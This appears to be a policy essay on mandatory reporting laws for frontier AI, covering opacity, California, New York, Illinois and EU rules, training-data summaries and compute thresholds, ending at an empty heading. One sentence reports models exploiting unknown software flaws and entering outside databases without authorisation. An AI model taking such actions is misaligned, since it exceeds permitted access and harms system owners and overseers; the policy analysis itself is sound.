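# Mandatory Reporting on AI Systems: What Governments Can Learn From It and What They Cannot

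## What makes an AI system a black box, and which reporting rules exist

Mandatory reporting laws require companies that build AI systems to publish specified information about them or give it to a public authority. Depending on the law, this information may be a plan for limiting severe risks, test results, a summary of the training data or a notice of an accident. Most of the newer rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

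Governments have long required listed companies to publish accounts and drug makers to report side effects. An accountant who doubts a figure in a company's accounts can trace it back to an invoice. Nobody can trace a large AI model's output very far, because even its developers do not fully understand how the model produces it. People use "black box" to mean both this lack of understanding and corporate secrecy, but a reporting rule affects the two very differently. The difference comes from how developers make these models.

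### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a mathematical formula with an enormous number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between a network's "neurons", which are small units of arithmetic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

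The weights start out random, and the first predictions are worthless. To improve them the developer collects trillions of tokens from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, and runs the formula over them. Each time, the model assigns some probability p to the token that really does come next, and the training program computes an error, usually −ln p. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61. At 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at certainty zero. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the slope of the error L with respect to that weight, and the program moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

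w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this update until it has worked through the data, adjusting billions of weights each time. Engineers choose the formula, the data and the step size, but nobody chooses the value of any particular weight.

Training takes a great deal of computation, which lawmakers have found useful because it is one of the few properties of a model that a developer can count before knowing what the model can do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, a model with 500 billion weights and 35 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or 1.05 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the threshold of 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use to define a frontier model. Many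 current models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those models only that fraction counts in the calculation. The figure is a total for all of training, though its unit, FLOP, is easily mistaken for a measure of computer speed.

The model produced by this first stage can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. Staff and contractors write examples of good answers or rate competing answers, and the training program adjusts the weights towards what they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score. On a coding problem, the score may depend on whether the finished code runs correctly. Both the New York act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* add the computation for these later stages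 to the total. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with standing instructions, filters and tools such as a web browser, and this whole product is what people usually mean by an AI system.

By the end of development, the developer has records of the data it gathered, the computation it paid for, the behaviour it rewarded and the tests it ran. It also has a file containing billions of numbers, which is much harder to understand. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the rules another programmer wrote. For example, a loan program that rejects everyone with an income below $20,000 has a line of code containing that rule. A language model has no such line for declining a request for a nerve agent recipe. Whether it declines depends on the joint effect of a vast number of weights on the exact words of the request, and the same weights also help it translate poems and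 correct spreadsheets. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can calculate what the model will do with a given input, but the calculation does not explain the result in human terms, so it gives little help in predicting what the model will do with the next input. Interpretability researchers try to explain the arithmetic in human terms, but they have only partly succeeded.

Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up each model. These models are still about as hard to explain as models whose weights are secret.

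### Three sources of opacity

The law professor Frank Pasquale made the black box a standard image in this debate with *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scoring, search engines and finance. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a system with hidden workings. Pasquale complained that companies were both, because they recorded the public in detail while hiding how they used the records. He distinguished three ways of hiding: real secrecy, such as a locked door or a password; legal secrecy, which obliges people to keep quiet about what they know; and obfuscation, where a company buries the relevant fact under masses of other material. Because people can stop doing all three, Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility".

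That definition suited a credit score better than it suits a frontier model. Alan Rubel, reviewing the book in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, asked whether the various black boxes had anything in common apart from being obscure. The question matters for drafting rules because a remedy for one kind of obscurity may do nothing for another. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) offers a useful answer by distinguishing three sources of opacity. The first is Pasquale's subject, deliberate secrecy by companies and states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read or write code. The third is machine learning itself, which optimises over far more dimensions than a person can reason about. Burrell illustrated the third with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network did not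 divide the task into steps like these, and pictures of its internal weights showed no method that a human reader would recognise. This was true even though the network was tiny compared with a modern language model and all of its workings were open to inspection.

Burrell's first source of opacity is secrecy, where a developer knows something but does not disclose it. The second is the reader's lack of expertise, where the information is available and someone understands it, but the reader does not. The third is inscrutability, where nobody, including the developer, understands how the system reaches its outputs.

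A reporting duty works differently on each. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model by asking it in a thousand different ways for help growing a dangerous virus. The model refuses 970 times and helps 30 times.

The developer records the result in an internal memo and releases the model without mentioning it. This is secrecy, and a duty to publish test results addresses it directly, because the developer already has the figure of 30 in 1,000 and the law can order it to disclose that figure.

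The developer's staff then go through the 30 failures and find no pattern. Some of the requests were blunt and others were disguised, and the model refused close paraphrases of them. This is a case of inscrutability, because even the developer cannot explain the failures. If a law demands the reason for them, the developer will either guess or admit that it does not know. The admission has some value to a regulator, but it does not make the model easier to understand.

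Suppose the developer publishes everything, and a legislator's assistant reads that the model complied in 3% of single attempts, with the outer filters switched off, on a set of requests that the company wrote itself. The assistant cannot tell whether 3% is alarming, and another hundred pages would make matters worse. Someone who knows how such tests work could help. Legislators can fund this expertise, which a publication duty alone does not provide. New York's act does so by charging large developers for the running costs of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form, which helps specialists with software but is of little use to the assistant.

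Reporting still has indirect benefits. Once test results are public, outside researchers can look for the pattern that the developer missed, and journalists can explain the 3% figure to everyone else. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company is unable or unwilling to explain a failure, so it can claim that "nobody understands these models" even when the relevant fact is recorded in an internal memo. A duty to report what the company knows makes that excuse harder to use. It does less about facts that nobody has gathered. If the developer never ran the thousand requests, it has no result to report, so the law would have to require the test as well.

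Transparency, explanation and accountability are separate demands, though public debate often treats them as one. Transparency means that outsiders can obtain facts about a system and about how its developer made, tested and used it. Explanation means a true account of why the system produced a particular output. Accountability means that an identifiable person or company must answer for what happened and faces a consequence if the answer is inadequate. Each can exist without the others. The developer in the invented case disclosed its 30 failures but could not explain them. A court can order a company to pay for damage even if no engineer can trace the damage to particular weights. Reporting laws mainly provide transparency, and they add some accountability when an authority can penalise a missing or false report.

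### The rules as of December 2026

Eight measures come up often in discussions of frontier AI reporting in the United States and Europe. Their status on 5 December 2026 was as follows.

- California's SB 1047 never became law: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after heavy industry opposition to a bill that included a "kill switch" for dangerous models.
- The EU AI Act became law in 2024; its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, while those for high-risk uses have yet to start.
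- California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of the data used to train generative AI, dates from September 2024 and has applied since 1 January 2026.
- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026; Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley records in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
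- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026 and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, starts mostly on 1 January 2027; the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor follow on 1 January 2028.
- The federal voluntary framework rests on an executive order of 2 June 2026, under which, Newsday reported, developers may let the government vet their most advanced systems for up to a month before release.
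- The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of promises by six AI companies about internal controls, audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; it is in operation but not legally binding.

Five of the eight are binding laws, and only three of those have begun to apply. California's SB 53 is the only state law written specifically for frontier models that has a compliance record to examine. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and New York's legislators rewrote much of their act to match it. SB 53 also influenced Illinois's law, which passed both chambers almost unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability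 for artificial intelligence developers*.

CSIS concludes from this sequence that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law resemble what the large developers were already doing. That is broadly right, but Illinois is a partial exception. Its law requires an annual independent audit, while California and New York both dropped mandatory outside checks from their bills before the final text. New York's legislature justified turning existing practice into law by finding that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry custom, but that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information.

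The federal measures are harder to assess, partly because the government has not published the June framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The programme for examining secretive companies is therefore also opaque in Burrell's first sense, because the state is keeping it secret.

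The federal government could also override the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers burdensome. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do this and also let the federal government block unsafe models, a stronger power than any in the state reporting laws.

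## Deciding what a disclosure is for

Legislators can agree to require a document without agreeing on who will use it, as they did with California's training-data law, AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill through the legislature. The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee wanted Californians to make informed purchases. The judiciary committee hoped for less bias, fewer false outputs and fewer problems over privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers, and it thought those workers should know what data lay behind the result. After opponents objected that the bill was vague and put trade secrets at risk, legislators kept the same aims but reduced the duty from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers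 give the number of data points in general ranges.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls transparency an instrumental goal, meaning its value lies in what people can do with it. A high-level summary might help a shopper a little, but it does nothing for a worker who wants to know whether a developer trained a hiring tool on her old emails. They need different documents, so a drafter has to choose between them, or write two duties, before deciding what goes on the form.

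### Four purposes

Most disclosures in AI laws serve one of four purposes: informing buyers, letting affected people claim their rights, warning an authority of danger, or producing evidence for later rules. In the earlier invented example, a developer's model helped with 30 of 1,000 requests about growing a virus. What the developer should report, and to whom, depends heavily on which purpose the law has.

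A hospital choosing between two models can use the 3% figure only if the rival developer reports a figure from the same test. Buyers need standard measurements in a standard format before they sign a contract. Nutrition labels and the safety ratings on new cars work this way. Buyers also need a real alternative, because a warning that applies equally to every product doesn't help them choose.

Someone with a legal claim needs facts about her own case rather than totals. A photographer gains little from learning that a model's training data included a billion images if she cannot find out whether hers were among them. The EU AI Act's training-data summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise and enforce their rights. Individuals have struggled to get such facts by asking. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy (2024) reported to California's privacy agency that researchers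 had difficulty when they asked several AI companies for the personal data held about them.

For an authority watching for danger, speed and detail matter most. It would want the 30 successful requests themselves within days, and it would want the developer to keep them out of the public report, where readers could use them as instructions. It also needs staff who can judge the material and the legal power to act on it.

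A legislature gathering evidence for later rules can wait longer, and no one has to act on any single report. But it needs the same measurement from every developer every year. Bommasani and colleagues add two other benefits of disclosure for governments. Officials who buy AI systems can check what they are buying, and regulators with few staff can see which companies to look at first.

One report rarely serves all four. Details that an authority needs may be too dangerous to publish, and a plain label that suits a buyer leaves out most of what a legislature would study.

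### Evidence for later rules: "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 rests mainly on the last of these purposes, which responds to a dilemma. If legislators act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for solid evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may leave society unprepared and possibly unable to limit the damage. Bommasani and colleagues took this "evidence dilemma" from an international survey of AI safety research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and proposed passing laws that generate evidence for later decisions.

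Under an approach called "trust but verify", the state relies on developers' expertise, since they know their own models best, and requires them to disclose what they find. It then makes sure others can check the claims by protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers and encouraging independent assessment.

The argument for checking draws on the history of two industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Energy companies commissioned or carried out sound climate research from the late 1960s onwards. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's later projections of warming proved 63% to 83% accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue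 that a company with a product to sell may hold the best evidence about the product's risks and have reasons to keep quiet, though they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers.

The comparison has limits. Companies in both industries already had the answer in their files, so a duty to disclose could have dealt with the secrecy. AI developers hold some knowledge of that kind, but for several serious risks they do not know the answer themselves. The tobacco case also shows that publishing the evidence may lead to little action. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, but the warning that companies had to print from 1966 was a single line that they had lobbied for, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts.

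*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, applies the argument to SB 53 a year after the law passed. The report notes that some hypothetical risks were documented during that year, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation. It presents the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic, a developer with a direct stake in such laws.

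The fourth purpose, gathering evidence for a later decision, is the easiest to claim and the hardest to test. A law meant to inform buyers has clearly failed if no buyer uses the disclosures, but a law meant to gather evidence can collect reports for years without visibly failing. Legislators who choose this purpose risk acting too late, the second half of their dilemma, unless they also decide who will analyse the reports, which decision the analysis will inform, and when they will make that decision.

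### The chain from disclosure to changed conduct

A disclosure meant to change what companies do works only if someone finds it, reads it, understands it and acts on it, for example by buying elsewhere, suing or opening an investigation. The company must then notice the response and change its conduct in the direction that legislators intended.

Fewer buyers remain at each step between reading a disclosure and acting on it. Suppose that 40% of a product's buyers read a disclosure, half of those understand it, and a quarter of those who understand it switch to a competitor. The company loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%, of its customers, and it may decide that losing them is cheaper than fixing the problem.

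Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 transparency policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the book, disclosure was frequently ineffective and sometimes made matters worse, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. Disclosure thus often failed at the company, before readers could act on it. Fung and his co-authors concluded that a policy works only if it can last and its designers start from what users need.

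In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham discussed the promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration and described further ways disclosure can fail to reduce risk. Busy people may lack the time or interest to switch to a safer product, or may have no real choice. Even if they switch, the company may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk. Graham also warned that disclosure rules are political compromises, which companies can shape to their own advantage.

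In home lending, the chain breaks at the reader, because American borrowers face some 50 federal disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and have not curbed predatory lending. With sesame labelling, it broke at the last stage. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, companies declared it in more products, since over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. People with the allergy got labels that looked more accurate but had fewer foods to choose from.

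In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider concluded from failures like these that most people neither understand nor benefit from the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article about algorithms by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, makes a different objection. It argues that looking inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that exposing a problem changes nothing if the people who see it have no power over those responsible. Ananny and Crawford also argue that people who treat transparency as an end in itself can mistake it for accountability.

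Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest against the first purpose, informing buyers, because that depends on large numbers of ordinary people reading the disclosure. It is much weaker when the reader is a specialist. One journalist who understands a test report can inform a million people who will never open it, and one rightsholder with a lawyer can bring a case. Shen and colleagues accept that full disclosures would overwhelm consumers and propose writing them for journalists, academics and nonprofits instead. Ananny and Crawford's objection still applies to specialists. A regulator with no power to act on a report is no better placed than a consumer, so a drafter has to provide the power to act along with the information.

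Graham urges the sceptics to be patient. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not standardise financial reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, who was advising President Roosevelt, called the laws "a modest first installment". Investors came to rely on the reports, accountants and rating agencies began to earn a living from them, and Congress tightened the rules after successive crises. This is good evidence that a weak disclosure law can become a strong one, although it took decades. Bommasani and colleagues, who compare AI with the slow adoption of seat belts, expect governments to have only a fraction of that time.

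### How much of the training data to disclose

Training data is the clearest example of a mismatch between a disclosure and its purpose, because Shen and colleagues sorted the possible disclosures by how much they reveal. Their lower level consists of documents about the data. Level 1a covers the datasets' size and sources, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. Level 1b covers the supply chain, meaning how the developer collected or licensed the data, which vendors it used, and what it paid the people who labelled examples.

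The upper level gives access to the data. At level 2a, membership access, someone submits a document and learns whether the training data contains it. Level 2b releases part of the data, such as a sample, and level 2c releases all of it. Shen and colleagues worked out the minimum a developer would have to disclose to answer various questions, some of which appear below.

| What someone wants to know | Minimum disclosure |
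|---|---|
| Does the data contain personal information? | Descriptions of the data and its collection (1a, 1b) |
| Does it contain my name or likeness? | Membership query (2a) |
| Did the developer license its data? | Description of the supply chain (1b) |
| Does it contain my copyrighted work? | Membership query (2a) |
| Does it contain the questions later used to test the model? | Membership query (2a) |
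| Does it represent the population fairly? | A large random sample, or all of it (2b, 2c) |
| Did the people who labelled it receive fair pay? | Description of the supply chain (1b) |

AB 2013 and the EU's public summary both stop at the first level. Shen and colleagues found no law that requires membership access. They call the difference between a law's stated aim and the disclosure it requires the "specification gap". This gap affects anyone asking whether the training data includes a particular person or work.

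Even full access to the training data would be the wrong requirement for some purposes. A legislator worried about biased outputs would learn more from tests of the finished model than from proof that its training data is representative, because a developer can train an unfair model on balanced data, or a fair one on unbalanced data by giving more weight to the under-represented examples.

### An author looks for one book

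Suppose a novelist wants to know whether OpenAI used her novel to train GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI holds the training dataset, so in principle it could check. The novelist cannot check because the dataset is secret, and reporting laws ought to be good at removing that obstacle.

The novelist starts with AB 2013. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the 12 items that the law requires a developer to cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain anything under copyright. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems together in five short paragraphs. It mentions publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data,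 which AI models generate. It also confirms that the company uses "data that may be protected by copyright". That description could apply to almost any novel published in her lifetime, so she can't tell from it whether OpenAI used hers.

Other companies' summaries would not help her much more. In its summary, which covers products from Search to YouTube, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Goodwin found Anthropic's summary more structured and informative, for instance about the company's use of a web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named any datasets.

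The EU summary looks more promising because developers have to fill in a common form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a developer to name its large public datasets, describe its other sources and list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can give a shorter list of domains.

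OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. The novelist learns that the model's training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens, some of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI names no other dataset and does not specify which of the archive's many dated versions it used. It describes the private datasets it obtained from others as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It lists kinds of website, such as research repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, where the form calls for domain names. OpenAI may justify this by pointing to the Commission's notice, which describes the entry as a summary in narrative form, but the form itself instructs developers to list the names.

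The two OpenAI documents are also hard to reconcile. According to the California summary, the company began collecting data in about 2018, but according to the EU summary, its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, before the company existed. The dates may refer to different things, but a reader has no way to tell.

Even a perfectly completed form would not settle the matter. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer's public text datasets came to 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 300 billion. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so a collection of more than two million novels could stay below the threshold and appear only in a general description. For licensed data, the form requires little more than a yes or no. Not every book reaches a developer through the web, either. Anthropic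 notes in its training notice that datasets from third parties may include "physical texts", and a list of domain names would not reveal a book scanned from paper.

The European Commission deliberately did not require developers to name individual works. It decided that doing so would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires and that developers' trade secrets needed protection. Its AI Office, which enforces the rule, does not check whether a developer used a particular work. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask whether they used content from a particular website, but answering is voluntary, and the answer would not identify individual books.

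The novelist could ask the model to recite her third chapter, but the result would not reliably show whether the model was trained on it. Models are trained on many texts that no one can get them to reproduce. They can also complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by piecing it together from similar fragments. Asking the model directly about its training data is no more reliable, since it has no access to the dataset.

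That leaves a query against the dataset itself. Even this needs careful design, because a book can be present in part. Suppose the novelist submits 50 long passages from different chapters. If two match, the developer may have collected reviews that quoted her. If 49 match, it almost certainly had the book. A search for exact wording would miss a translation or a close paraphrase, so the rule would have to define what counts as a match. Someone with access to the data would also have to confirm that the developer ran the search honestly.

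OpenAI opposes such a duty. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that the company's copyright policy counsel told California legislators in December 2025 that they should not require developers to tell copyright holders whether a dataset contains their works. The company pointed to its growing cooperation with publishers. That cooperation may help publishers that have a contract, but it does not tell the novelist whether her book was in the dataset. Confirmation that it was would give her a fact on which to base a claim, as the EU summary was meant to do, though she could still lose if the courts decide that training on copyrighted books is lawful.

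### Whether developers change what they do

Publication has depended heavily on enforcement. The EU duty to publish summaries of training content for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026 and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, a few days before enforcement began. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, and the lab believes that another 46 models lack one.

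The threat of fines therefore led developers to publish summaries, though most were thin. The lab grades each summary on transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (whether anyone could act on it). GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and those for most of Anthropic's models received a C and a D+. The grades reflect the lab's own standards and do not measure whether the summaries are accurate. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of August, no developer had listed the websites it crawled. But a few developers, such as the French company Pleias and the publicly minded Swiss AI Initiative, earned an A or A+ on both counts, so the form can be completed well. These developers may also have less to fear from competitors and copyright lawsuits.

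None of this is evidence that any developer now trains its models differently. Shen and colleagues call the gap between disclosing a practice and changing it the "impact gap", and they doubt that customers will close it. Most large developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. If every model that writes good news copy learned from copyrighted journalism, a customer who objects has no alternative to switch to. A developer can also technically comply with the law by using phrases like "publicly available online content", or relabel its datasets and keep using them.

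Developers have an incentive to use such phrases. A developer that names a dataset full of pirated books gives the copyright holders grounds to sue. Under AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court, the penalty for disclosing too little is at most $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. With fines that large, a candid summary might cost a developer less than a vague one, but only if the AI Office treats vagueness as a violation. The office is now investigating whether developers' summaries comply.

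## Deciding who must report and what they must write

California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in the state, regardless of size. The frontier laws target far fewer companies. In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), California legislators say they want to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. Drafters with that aim need a measurable way to separate the two groups, and so far legislators have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model and its developer's revenue.

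### Drawing the line at computation

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set their line ten times higher, and plenty of models can fit between the two. Consider one with 2 × 10^11 active parameters, the weights it uses for each token, and 5 × 10^13 tokens of training text. At six operations per active parameter per token, training takes

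6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

That is six times the EU's threshold and 60% of California's, so the developer would have to assess the model's risks and report on them to the EU, but it would have no obligations to California under SB 53.

This calculation covers only the first stage of training, but SB 53 also counts the computation used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the developer used another 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, two-thirds as many as in the first stage, the total would reach 10^26, and any further training would make the model a frontier model under the act. The act also covers a developer from the start of a training run if it intends to exceed the 10^26 threshold.

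The definition is harder to apply when two companies share the work. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and who used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation on it. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. Read literally, the act does not cover the start-up, which seems sensible. But if one company releases the weights of a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations and another company trains it with 4 × 10^25 more, the finished model exceeds the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company used that much itself, so arguably nobody has to report on the model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models close this gap. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, and the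 second company here used more than half.

A fixed line also covers more models every year. The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the line. Kumar and Manning also tried setting the line at a tenth of the largest training run to date, and expected it to catch about 15 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model could fall below the line because a competitor trained a bigger one, without being any less dangerous.

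### Capable models below the line

These proposals all treat computation as a stand-in for capability, but legislators have a reason to doubt that it is a good one. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and added that outsiders had usually overestimated Claude's training computation.

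*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the act requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so even a very large company can release a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The act does not cover a company whose models all stay below the threshold, however capable those models are.

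Critics of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, argued that a fixed computation threshold could catch routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year would take 10^26 next year, just outside the legal definition, and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after.

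Outsiders also struggle to tell which models are over the threshold. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no computation figure, Our World in Data reports, and many of those are the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When a developer keeps the figure secret, Epoch may estimate it from the hardware, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If 25,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, the total would be about 7.8 × 10^25. With 50,000 chips it would be about 1.6 × 10^26, so an outsider who is unsure of the number of chips can't tell whether SB 53 applies. The act does not make developers publish the figure or explain why they consider a model exempt. A law could end this secrecy by adding one line to a form. The EU AI Act goes some way towards this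 by requiring developers to notify the Commission when a model meets the EU threshold.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the efficient models, along with many that pose little danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. The EU can already do this, because the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California has less flexibility. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. The factors the department must consider include whether developers can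 tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold lets developers predict whether they will be covered, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, the average prediction error at the end of the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on development. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems, so a legal threshold based on loss alone would miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

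### Drawing the line around the company

SB 53 imposes its fullest duties only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large group from avoiding these duties by developing its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of the danger its models pose. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and trained the most capable model in the world would not have to publish a safety framework if it sold nothing. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 does not count as large until 2028.

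Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a bigger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. They would regulate the company rather than the model, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that training computation is an unreliable guide to capability, and that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its weights and what it does with models before releasing them. Financial regulators likewise supervise the whole bank as well as approving individual products. A spending test would cover Anthropic even if a particular Claude model needed little computation.

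Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes a similar approach, covering any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Ball, who also advised on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, has since joined OpenAI, which any such rule would cover.

A company test has the opposite weakness, since it misses a small team that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and better algorithms make such a team more likely. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that legislators may then have to act again. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies with both high computation and high revenue, so a company can avoid them by falling below either threshold. A law that applied to any company with very high AI spending, or with any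 model over the computation threshold, would cover both a large company that trains its models efficiently and a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The regulator would have more reports to read, but probably from a few dozen companies at most.

### The burden on small companies

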